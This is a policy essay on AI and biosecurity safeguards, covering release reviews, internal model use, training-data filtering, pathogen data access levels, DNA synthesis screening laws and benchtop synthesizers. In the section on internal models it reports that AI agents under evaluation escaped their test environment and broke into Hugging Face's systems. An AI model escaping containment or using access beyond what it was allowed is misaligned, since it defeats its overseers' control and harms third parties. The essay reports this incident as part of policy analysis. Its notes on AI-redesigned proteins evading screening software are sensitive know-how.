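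Replacing cryptography may take even longer. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the details and brought forward their own switch to newer standards to the first half of 2027, so even well-funded companies that are rushing may need up to seven months. A 2022 presidential memorandum had set 2035 as the goal for American federal systems.

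Toner admits that the buffer may prove too short. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a federal government slowed by decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures. If they are right, their own proposal is weaker, because such a government is unlikely to prepare thousands of hospitals and utilities in the few months before a capability spreads.

Restriction and preparation work better together, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) called adaptation a "crucial complement" to limits on capabilities. Delaying a capability's spread by a few months helps most when a small number of companies can do the preparation, such as fixing a browser that hundreds of millions of people use. When preparation takes years, starting early matters much more than a few extra months.

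A review before release adds little unless it also delays the developers who are catching up. It would delay those who learn from the released model, for example by distilling it, but not those who can reach the same capability independently. At best, the executive order's 30 days would lengthen a 93-day lag by about a third, while the 90 days in the draft would have nearly doubled it.

### Models inside the company

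Release checks don't cover models that a developer uses only internally. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A review before public release would have come too late to prevent this. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were also unreleased.

Internal use is hard to regulate under laws written for products. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, but some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. Barnett proposes that the government monitor what a developer runs as soon as it has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, and watch for attempts to copy the weights elsewhere.

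Strict release rules might make internal use more attractive. A company waiting months for approval can use the model to write code and help train its successor, while outside researchers cannot study it. A waiting period before internal use, like the one Amodei proposes for AI research, would cover this stage, but officials would need access to the company's computing records to enforce it.

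## Biological data and AI design tools

Release rules are easiest to apply when a few companies build the most important models. But biological design tools come from many research groups, mostly at universities, and these groups often publish their code and data. The scarcest input for building these tools is usually laboratory data, not compute.

### Why compute is a weak choke point

A chatbot answers in ordinary language, while a design tool usually produces a sequence, a structure or a score. A medical researcher might use such a tool to design a protein that attaches to a virus, or to predict whether a mutation causes disease. Chatbot developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a design tool has no information about what its user intends. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that most protection must come from controls outside the model.

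Training a design tool is cheap by the standards of leading AI companies. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues estimate in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the larger version of Evo 2 took 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At the rental price used earlier for general models, that much computing would cost about $5 million. The training run used less than a quarter of the computing set as the European Union's threshold and about a fortieth of California's. Its predecessor, Evo 1, took 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $28,000.

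Most tools need far less compute. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found training runs as small as 10^17 FLOP. One H100 chip could finish such a run in about four minutes, so a compute threshold low enough to cover it would also cover student coursework. Epoch AI thinks a lack of data holds back progress in this field more than a lack of compute does.

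Compute may also be a poor guide to danger, as GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, give an example for each of four risk levels. Their example at the second-lowest level is a large general model trained on sequences from across all life but not tested in the laboratory. Their example at the highest level is a model of any size trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new experiments on their variants.

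### What the tools can and cannot do

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), written by a committee of American experts, assessed three possible misuses. It found that existing tools could design toxins, though the harm would probably be local. They might also predict some features related to virulence (how severe a disease the pathogen causes), but the data were too limited to guide reliable changes to a pathogen. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to. In every case, someone would still have to physically produce what the tool designed and test it.

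The finding about viruses now needs qualifying. In August 2026, Common Dreams reported on a paper in *Science* by researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute. They used a genome model to write hundreds of new genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, then made and tested the designs, and 16 worked. This goes far beyond what the committee described, but it is weak evidence about human pandemics, because researchers can safely test hundreds of bacteriophages on a dish of bacteria but have no comparable way to test whether a virus would spread among people.

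Other progress has been slower. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, found that developers were still refining existing tools rather than fundamentally changing them. Large biological models still struggled to predict the effects of viral mutations, and specialized tools often did better than general ones.

The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy that treats data as an early warning. For example, if somebody assembles a dataset that clearly links viral sequences to virulence, government agencies should test whether models can predict or design virulence. The warning is useful because producing such a dataset takes a lot of laboratory work, whereas training a model on it may take days.

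### Leaving data out of training

A developer can try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model by withholding the data that would teach it. For Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms that include animals, plants and fungi. They then checked the result in three ways:

- The model was poor at predicting the genomes of these viruses.
- Its scores for mutations had no correlation with the measured effects on proteins from human viruses. On bacterial and human proteins, it was competitive with the best models of its kind.
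- When testers tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the output was effectively random.

These checks compare Evo 2's performance on different organisms, so they do not show how much the exclusion achieved. Measuring that would require comparing Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on the missing genomes. Other large models also do badly on viral mutations, so Evo 2 might have been fairly weak on these mutations anyway. Exclusion worked less well for ESM3, a protein model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that testers could often get ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins even though its developers had removed sensitive sequences from the training data.

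O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran a better-controlled experiment, though on language models. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only the data. One model received unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strict filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, or 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase of training. A milder filter, used only in the final phase, passed flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which kept the harmless ones. This filter removed 5 percent of documents in that phase, compared with 9.4 percent for the strict filter. The classifier added less than 1 percent to the compute.

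The test used multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Such tests are easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original set, where guessing among four options should score 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scored each answer separately, so the model could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models stayed weak through further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

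In general, though, later training can restore some of what a developer withheld. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the question, so a chatbot with a search engine might look up what it never learned. The models were small, and the questions tested knowledge of facts, not the ability to help with laboratory work. The study is good evidence that filtering takes few resources and does little unintended damage, but weaker evidence of how much filtering would hinder a capable attacker.

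Some leading companies may already filter this way. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, reports in its *2025 in Review* that it has given them lists of dangerous biological topics for this purpose.

### Restricting data at the source

Filtering training data limits only the models of developers who do it, since anyone else can train on the same data as long as it is public. In early 2026, a group that included Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins and the law professor Doni Bloomfield proposed in *Science* that governments restrict a narrow class of new pathogen data before developers can get it. Axios reported in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that Pannu is concerned about specialized models that learn from data linking viral genes to traits such as transmissibility, not about standard chatbots.

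A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five "biosecurity data levels" (BDLs).

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is nearly all biology | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and download limits |
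| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Approved use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screened users, in a secure environment |

The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with Pannu, puts the restricted share at an estimated 1 percent of biological data.

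Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the detailed rules. A typical decision would go as follows:

1. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist classifies the project, ideally with a simple tool that the Board provides.
2. An institutional or regional committee reviews the classification within a guaranteed time.
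3. The Board or its delegates review the more worrying kinds of experiment themselves.
4. A scientist who disagrees can appeal to an independent body.

The rules would bind private companies as well as government grantees. Bloomfield and colleagues want a separate board because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has run many earlier oversight schemes, is also the main funder of the research. If Congress is slow to act, they would let the NIH start with rules for its own grantees.

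Approved researchers would use the most sensitive data in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to run on a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before anything leaves. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study health records in a similar way. Nobody has shown that the approach works for large AI training runs, which would need a lot of secure computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want public money to build that computing power.

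New pathogen data have some of the advantages of chips as a choke point, because they are expensive to produce and require expert staff. Most of the data in the upper levels come from the United States, according to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, so conditions on American grants could cover much of the supply. But a dataset is much easier to copy than a chip, so one leak, or one country that publishes freely, could undo the restriction.

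The proposal also does not restrict data that is already public, because nobody can withdraw it. How much that matters depends on how fast the field grows. If the stock of sensitive data doubled every two years, a rate invented for illustration, half of it would be new after two years and more than 80 percent after five. The restriction would then do little at first and more later. It could slow the improvement of dangerous tools but could not make existing tools less capable.

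A harder problem is that the levels may be drawn in the wrong place. They are based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, not just sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, citing the bacteriophage work. If larger models can do the same for human viruses, the top two levels would protect little, and governments would have to restrict ordinary sequences much more tightly. Jaime Yassif of NTI says how broad the restrictions need to be is an open question.

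### Checking who uses a tool

Developers can also control access to the finished tool. Carter and Butchello propose checks that depend on the tool's risk and on how much of it the user gets. With hosted access, users send requests to a model on the host's computers, so the host keeps the control it would lose by releasing the weights.

| Risk of the tool | Who may download it | Who may use a hosted version |
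|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason to need it | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
| High | The same, with a specific project that requires it | The same, with a reason to need it |

Google DeepMind does something like this with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only academic and other noncommercial users can download the weights.

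In Epoch AI's survey, only 3.2 percent of the models had any documented safeguard, and more than half of those were leading language models. Excluding leading language models, only 1.4 percent had one, or about 17 models. Users could access 3.8 percent of the models only through a hosted service, while 46 percent had public training data. The survey relied mostly on AI to read the papers, and it would miss any safeguard that the developers didn't mention.

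A low percentage is not alarming in itself, because most of these tools do harmless things such as finding drug candidates. But RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that an earlier index, which RAND compiled with the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, rated 13 of 57 leading tools "Red", its label for high concern. Governments could start with tools like these and ignore the other thousand.

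University groups may struggle to check identities and project plans, because checking takes staff and the student who built the tool may leave within a year or two. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms that host tools and do the checking. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their own people. It argues that checking people is more reliable than checking requests, since nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence what a new protein will do.

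AI agents may weaken all of these controls. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that agents reduce the expertise needed to run design tools and may learn to reproduce a restricted tool's functions from published research. It also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough. The brief recommends coordinating controls across the agent, the tool and the computers they run on, with DNA synthesis screening as a further barrier.

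American policy requires almost none of this. The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research does not prohibit purely computational work, including building models, unless it involves an entity such as a country of concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). One Senate bill would have the government set standards to make biological datasets ready for AI. Officials could classify data by level while standardizing them, but if nobody does, the bill could put more sensitive data within developers' reach.

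### Vaccines, outbreaks and fairness

The data that would help somebody design a virus to escape immunity also help vaccine makers prepare for a virus that evolves to escape it naturally. Excluding such data from training can therefore make a model less useful for research. Evo 2, for example, fails on human viruses, so it is of little use to the people who study them. The National Academies note that the most competitive AI models use all the data available, so developers who exclude large amounts may fall behind.

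Secure access would reduce this drawback but could add delay. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, which would be far too long in a pandemic, and scientists complain that some decisions seem arbitrary. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, is collecting data on possible future diseases to support a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of an outbreak. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* cites CEPI's database as an example of how much countermeasure research gains from large, well-organized datasets.

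*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how data levels would have worked at the start of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. In 2020 this would have released data on the new coronavirus, but only after officials had recognized the outbreak. It might not have released earlier data on related coronaviruses, which vaccine designers also needed. Specialists who already had approval could have started at once, but the many scientists who switched to COVID-19 that spring would have had to apply for access. An exemption that took effect automatically and covered the virus's close relatives would avoid most of these delays.

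A poorly designed download limit could disrupt disease surveillance by interrupting automated systems that download thousands of sequences to look for new variants. Laboratories that track influenza or livestock diseases constantly produce new viral sequences, which fall under BDL-1. Logs and download limits are mild restrictions, and GISAID, the main database for influenza and coronavirus sequences, already requires users to register and accept its terms.

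Restrictions could also be unfair to the countries where the viruses come from. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization, objecting that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. A country in the same position might be just as unwilling to share samples if its own scientists then needed an American board's permission to use the results. Carter and Butchello found that checks on users also favor established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria and human reviewers, and note that free hosted access would help scientists who cannot afford the computers to run a downloaded model. Countries that supply samples would probably want guaranteed access to the data and a say in the rules before agreeing to any restrictions on it.

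Secrecy also hinders safety research. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model can do if they cannot see the data behind it. A board that restricts data would therefore need to give access to independent evaluators as well as vaccine researchers.

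## Orders for synthetic DNA

Sequences from design tools and public databases are digital, so a researcher who wants to use one in a laboratory usually has to order the DNA. The supplier can check the order and the customer before making the DNA.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, reports that they and their research partners assessed more than 200 other possible choke points, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Nobody can guess a customer's purpose from an order for pipettes, but an order for part of the smallpox genome is an obvious reason to ask questions. Long, accurate DNA is also hard to make. Only about 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, with 33 percent of them in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union.

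A group that already has a live pathogen doesn't need to synthesize one, and IFP considers live pathogens a comparably important choke point. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says scientists also have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch (Wang Fang, 2026, *The United States Introduces New Rules on Synthetic DNA*).

### From order to delivery

A careful supplier handles an order in four steps:

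1. **Sequence check.** Software compares the order with a database of sequences of concern. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the American framework of 2024 told suppliers to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA.
2. **Customer check.** The supplier confirms the customer's identity and looks at the customer's institution, publications and any sanctions.
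3. **Human review.** If the software finds a match, an employee decides whether the sequence is really hazardous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Some matches pose no known risk.
4. **Decision.** The supplier makes and ships the order or refuses it, keeps a record, and may report the customer to the authorities.

The sequence check is cheap, because free software can screen thousands of letters a second. The customer check costs more: IFP cites a study that put it at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so a manual check would add 7 to 20 percent to the cost of a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted check would add less than 2 percent. A researcher who buys from three suppliers has to pass three checks. IFP suggests a shared credential that the researcher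 could get once and show to all three.

Delays are harder to quantify. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally causes a company to lose a sale. He doesn't say how often either happens or how long customers wait.

False alarms could account for most of the reviewers' work because dangerous orders are so rare. Suppose one order in a million is dangerous and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers would see about 10,000 false alarms for every dangerous order. Both numbers are invented, but with any plausible figures, nearly every flagged customer is innocent. Short sequences make the problem worse because they contain less information, so it is harder to tell whether a match indicates a dangerous order.

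### Accuracy and coverage

A 2025 test suggested that many suppliers would ship potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP reports that unpublished studies support the general finding. In *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, Franz (2026) describes a Microsoft-led study, published in *Science* in October 2025, which found that AI-redesigned proteins could escape screening software. The software's developers then improved it until it missed only about 3 percent of them.

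In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Microsoft's chief scientific officer tested four improved tools on shorter fragments (Horvitz, 2026). Two of them reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the other two. The software therefore works fairly well, at least against the redesigns that researchers have tried.

Good software is not enough if a customer can keep trying other suppliers. Suppose each of 20 suppliers independently misses 5 percent of dangerous orders. The chance that at least one of them would miss a given order is

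1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent.

In practice, the suppliers' mistakes are probably not independent. If all 20 used the same software and it always failed on the same orders, the chance would be only 5 percent, but those orders would get past every supplier. A common standard makes shopping around less useful, but it also makes suppliers miss the same orders.

Suppliers that don't screen at all are a bigger problem. If a share c of suppliers screen and each of those misses a share m of dangerous orders, a customer who picks a supplier at random has the order filled with probability

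1 − c × (1 − m).

If dangerous orders are spread evenly across suppliers, 80 percent of suppliers screen, and their software misses 5 percent of the dangerous orders it checks, then 24 percent of dangerous orders go undetected. Perfect software would reduce this share only to 20 percent. Persuading half of the remaining suppliers to screen would reduce it to about 15 percent, even with the imperfect software.

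The table extends this to a customer who makes up to five attempts, still choosing at random and with 5 percent of orders missed. In the last column, half of all refusals prevent further attempts, because the police step in or the customer gives up.

| Suppliers that screen | Filled at first attempt | Filled within five attempts | Filled within five, if half of refusals end the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
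| 20% | 81% | Over 99% | 90% |
| 50% | 53% | 98% | 69% |
| 80% | 24% | 75% | 38% |
| 95% | 10% | 40% | 17% |
| 100% | 5% | 23% | 9% |

If refusals have no consequences, raising coverage from 20 to 50 percent achieves almost nothing. IFP describes a more detailed model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, in which screening also does little until more than 50 to 60 percent of suppliers take part. IFP's target is 80 percent by 2030, though it says that figure is not a threshold. In the simple model above, much of the benefit comes after 80 percent.

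These percentages are shares of companies, not of sales. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who screen voluntarily, had most of the market in 2022, but a malicious customer might be able to use a small supplier outside it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without announcing it.

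IFP wants malicious customers to remain unsure which suppliers screen orders. It compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps the police find stolen cars. Fewer than 2 percent of cars had one in American cities that adopted it, but car theft fell sharply because thieves couldn't tell which cars those were. A small remaining risk matters much more with DNA than with cars, though, because one unscreened order might contribute to a pandemic.

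### Sharing alerts

When a supplier refuses an order today, the others may never hear about it. If they were alerted and all refused to serve that customer, the customer would have only one attempt. In the example with 20 suppliers, the chance of success would fall from 64 percent to 5 percent. If each alert stopped the customer only half the time, the chance would be about 9.5 percent. Even an unreliable alert system could therefore reduce the chance of success more than a large improvement in screening software. To get from 64 percent to 9.5 percent through better accuracy alone, each supplier would have to cut its miss rate from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

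An alert only helps if it arrives before the other suppliers ship, and a supplier that doesn't screen orders will probably ignore it. Police reports are useful against customers who turn to such suppliers, because an investigation can stop a customer wherever they order next. Sharing information would also help suppliers notice orders that look harmless separately but are worrying together. IFP says work on an industry-wide clearinghouse for this has begun but still has a long way to go.

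A DNA order can reveal a customer's unpublished idea or next product, so a clearinghouse that collected complete orders would be a tempting target for spies and competitors. One system, SecureDNA, addresses this with cryptography. The supplier's software puts each piece of an order through a mathematical transformation that nobody can practically reverse. The system then compares the results with a list of hazards transformed the same way, so the database never receives the order in readable form. The supplier gets back a timestamped record, which it could later use to prove to an auditor that it screened the order.

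False alarms are more harmful when suppliers share them. A wrong decision by one company delays a researcher by a few days, but a shared alert could cut the researcher off from every supplier. A system for sharing alerts therefore needs a quick way to clear people who were wrongly flagged, and someone responsible for running it.

### The law so far

In 2006, an American advisory board recommended paying attention to DNA orders. The industry formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The federal government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 but did not make screening a condition of research funding until 2024.

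The first stage of the 2024 framework was due to start on April 26, 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. On May 5, 2025, in a broader order on biological research, President Trump told his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

The table shows the main rules and proposals as of early December 2026.

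| Rule | Status | Who has to comply | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Issued November 2026, in full force October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Loss of funding, for up to five years |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | Before a Senate committee | All companies selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the US | Audits, surprise tests, damages of up to $750,000 |
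| California's AB 1864 | Signed September 30, 2026 | Companies producing in California or selling to customers there | Up to $5,000 a day |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected 2027 | All companies making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Audits, fines of up to 5% of global revenue |
| UK guidance | Published October 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | None |

The new federal policy requires grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* (2026) explains that these suppliers must check every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check who is buying, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers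 itself, whereas the 2024 framework let suppliers vouch for their own compliance.

The policy doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, which is a serious gap. An estimated 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, and a malicious buyer is unlikely to apply for a grant. But the policy also affects other buyers, because a supplier that wants federally funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone. IFP mentions a German supplier that began using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that the United States accounts for 30 to 40 percent of world purchases and think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders.

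A later president could also withdraw the policy, and NIST's duties depend on available funding. According to Wang, Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the change from voluntary to verified screening is real progress, but that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money.

Congress could close the gap by passing the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill that Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for every supplier in the American market. Auditors would check that suppliers had screened orders and customers properly, and testers would place trial orders at random intervals. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approval. Courts could fine individuals up to $500,000 and companies up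 to $750,000. The department would have to review its rules at least every two years.

The bill would also require suppliers to be able to send information about suspicious orders to a common system, in a form that protects customers' privacy. It would exempt customer information from public-records requests.

A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, has been with a House committee since August (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). A narrower bill on technical standards reached the Senate in July (BillTrack50, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. NTI wants lawmakers to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in the next Congress. If drafting the rules then took a year, binding rules would take effect in 2028 at the earliest.

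California has moved faster, but GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) shows that its law holds suppliers to the federal framework as it stood in September 2024 unless the state legislature adopts later changes. The federal government replaced that framework five weeks after the governor signed the law. The 2024 framework's stricter provisions, which include checking stretches of 50 nucleotides instead of 200, do not apply in California until October 13, 2027. By then the new federal policy should be in full force, so many suppliers will have to follow two sets of rules that largely overlap.

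Suppliers in California also have to post a public statement that they comply. This helps honest customers and puts pressure on lax suppliers, but it conflicts with IFP's wish to keep malicious customers from knowing which suppliers screen. The conflict is smaller where screening is compulsory, because customers don't know which suppliers are breaking the law by not screening.

The European proposal has the heaviest fines for large companies. Its fine of 5 percent of global revenue exceeds the $750,000 in S. 3741 for any company with revenue above $15 million. National governments would do the audits, so enforcement might vary by country. China, which has the most gene-length suppliers, has no national screening policy, although large Chinese companies such as BGI have joined the consortium and say they follow its standards.

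Britain still relies on guidance, but IFP reports that the government named compulsory screening a priority in 2025. An analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that compulsory screening there would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. This implies costs of about £60 million a year. The benefit comes from preventing pandemics, so the estimate depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. On these figures, screening would still break even if the true benefit were only about 29% of the estimate.

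### The industry's case, and researchers' worries

Many DNA suppliers are asking for regulation. Gammack calls the present system "largely an honor system". A responsible company pays for screening and sometimes turns away an order that a competitor without screening can then accept. It gets little in return, since most of the benefit goes to the public. Gammack wants one federal standard, with audits and penalties, instead of differing state laws. IFP reports that the Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have also signed a letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

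Gammack's company already screens, so a rule that raised its competitors' costs would help it. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, and that regulation could protect the large suppliers as a result. They suggest public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers can buy screening if they can't afford to build their own. Existing free software should also help. The industry's argument is persuasive despite its self-interest, because one careless supplier puts everyone at risk.

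Researchers worry that a week's wait for a gene can hold up an experiment, and that newcomers and scientists at little-known institutions may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose. Gammack admits that deciding whether a purpose is legitimate can come down to subjective judgment. S. 3741 would let suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with good records, and would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. These measures would help most customers, but would do less for independent scientists and new companies, which have no track record yet.

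Wang reports that Esvelt expects the federal policy to add greatly to the workload of university biosafety officers. NTI points out that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so cautious universities may impose stricter purchasing rules than the government requires. Reporting could also worry customers, because verified screening services will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If most flags are false alarms, innocent scientists' names could end up in police files unless NIST sets sensible procedures for what to report and when to delete the records.

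### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, which is faster than waiting for a delivery and keeps a company's designs private. It also removes the supplier that would have checked the order. In April 2024, *Gene Synthesis Screening*, by NSCEB, a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology, predicted that within two to five years (between 2026 and 2029) these machines would make sequences as long as the smallest viruses' genomes.

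The simplest control is to check who buys a DNA synthesis machine, as a supplier checks a customer. But a laboratory can resell the machine, and one approved buyer may have dozens of users, so the machine itself needs to check each job. Federal guidance already recommended that manufacturers identify sequences of concern before synthesis, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. The November policy requires grant recipients' new machines to run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorized. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

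Some companies won't connect equipment containing trade secrets to the internet, so some DNA synthesizers will be used offline. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that modern cryptography can make central screening secure even for these machines. It also recommends security certification, since a built-in check is useful only if the owner cannot easily remove it. Its author, Max Langenkamp, proposes recording and verifying every buyer's identity and checking it against government watch lists. Customers who want to make sequences of concern would also need a biosafety authority to approve the intended use.

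Reagents, the chemicals that the machines use up, are another possible choke point. Some machines accept only sealed cartridges from their manufacturer, which can then see roughly how much DNA each customer is making and can stop deliveries, much as ASML can withhold parts for lithography machines. Other machines work with chemicals from several suppliers, so a rule would have to cover all of them to have the same effect. Langenkamp calls for standardized screening of reagent sales as well as machine sales.

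None of this does much about machines already in laboratories. The federal policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back but doesn't require them to, and Gronvall worries that existing machines could be misused. IFP says there are still few benchtop machines and that building in controls now would be far easier than retrofitting thousands later. This makes them one of the rare cases where a government could act before a choke point weakens. However, Joshua Monrad, Janika Schmitt and Tessa Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing the machines.

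Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio are also less confident than they were about the wider system. They say technical advances over the past six months mean that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, and that AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further fixes. They expect better software and checks on shorter sequences to help, and they still fund synthesis screening. But they accept that it could become less reliable than they had hoped, and have started a second program on live pathogens, contract research companies and automated laboratories.

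## Laboratory work and research funding

Synthetic DNA does nothing until someone uses it in an experiment, which takes practical skill, equipment, suitable premises and money. Governments have a lot of influence at this stage because they pay for much of the research, but they have much less influence over skill.

### Who can refuse

| Bottleneck | Who controls it | What they can do | Main gap |
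|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on skill | Universities and employers, loosely | Choose whom to train | Many people already have it |
| Equipment | Manufacturers and resellers | Check buyers | Ordinary laboratories need the same machines |
| Dangerous pathogens | Government registries | Register laboratories, vet staff, inspect | New or unlisted organisms |
| High-containment space | Institutions and whoever pays for the building | Review projects, refuse access | Reckless people may not use it |
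| Money | Public agencies, foundations, companies | Attach conditions to grants | Other sources of money |
| Publication | Journals | Review, edit or reject papers | The experiment is already over |

Registration is the strictest of these controls because it applies no matter who funds the work. An American laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program to keep a listed pathogen or toxin, and the FBI checks the people who will handle it. The program does not cover unlisted organisms.

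University biosafety committees review many experiments before they start. NIH makes such a committee a condition of its grants, but its guidelines, now nearly 50 years old, cover only work with engineered or synthetic genetic material. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending them to all biohazards and cutting paperwork for low-risk research. According to NIH's comparison of the current and proposed rules (2026), the committees would oversee work with natural human pathogens and toxins for the first time. Institutions would also have to report every incident at the two highest of the four biosafety levels. Committee members often work for the institution whose projects they review, so they know the laboratories well but may not want to obstruct their colleagues.

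### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, AI models could answer difficult questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an account published by the AI evaluation organization METR (2026). The account is by one of the researchers who then tested whether this ability helps beginners do laboratory work.

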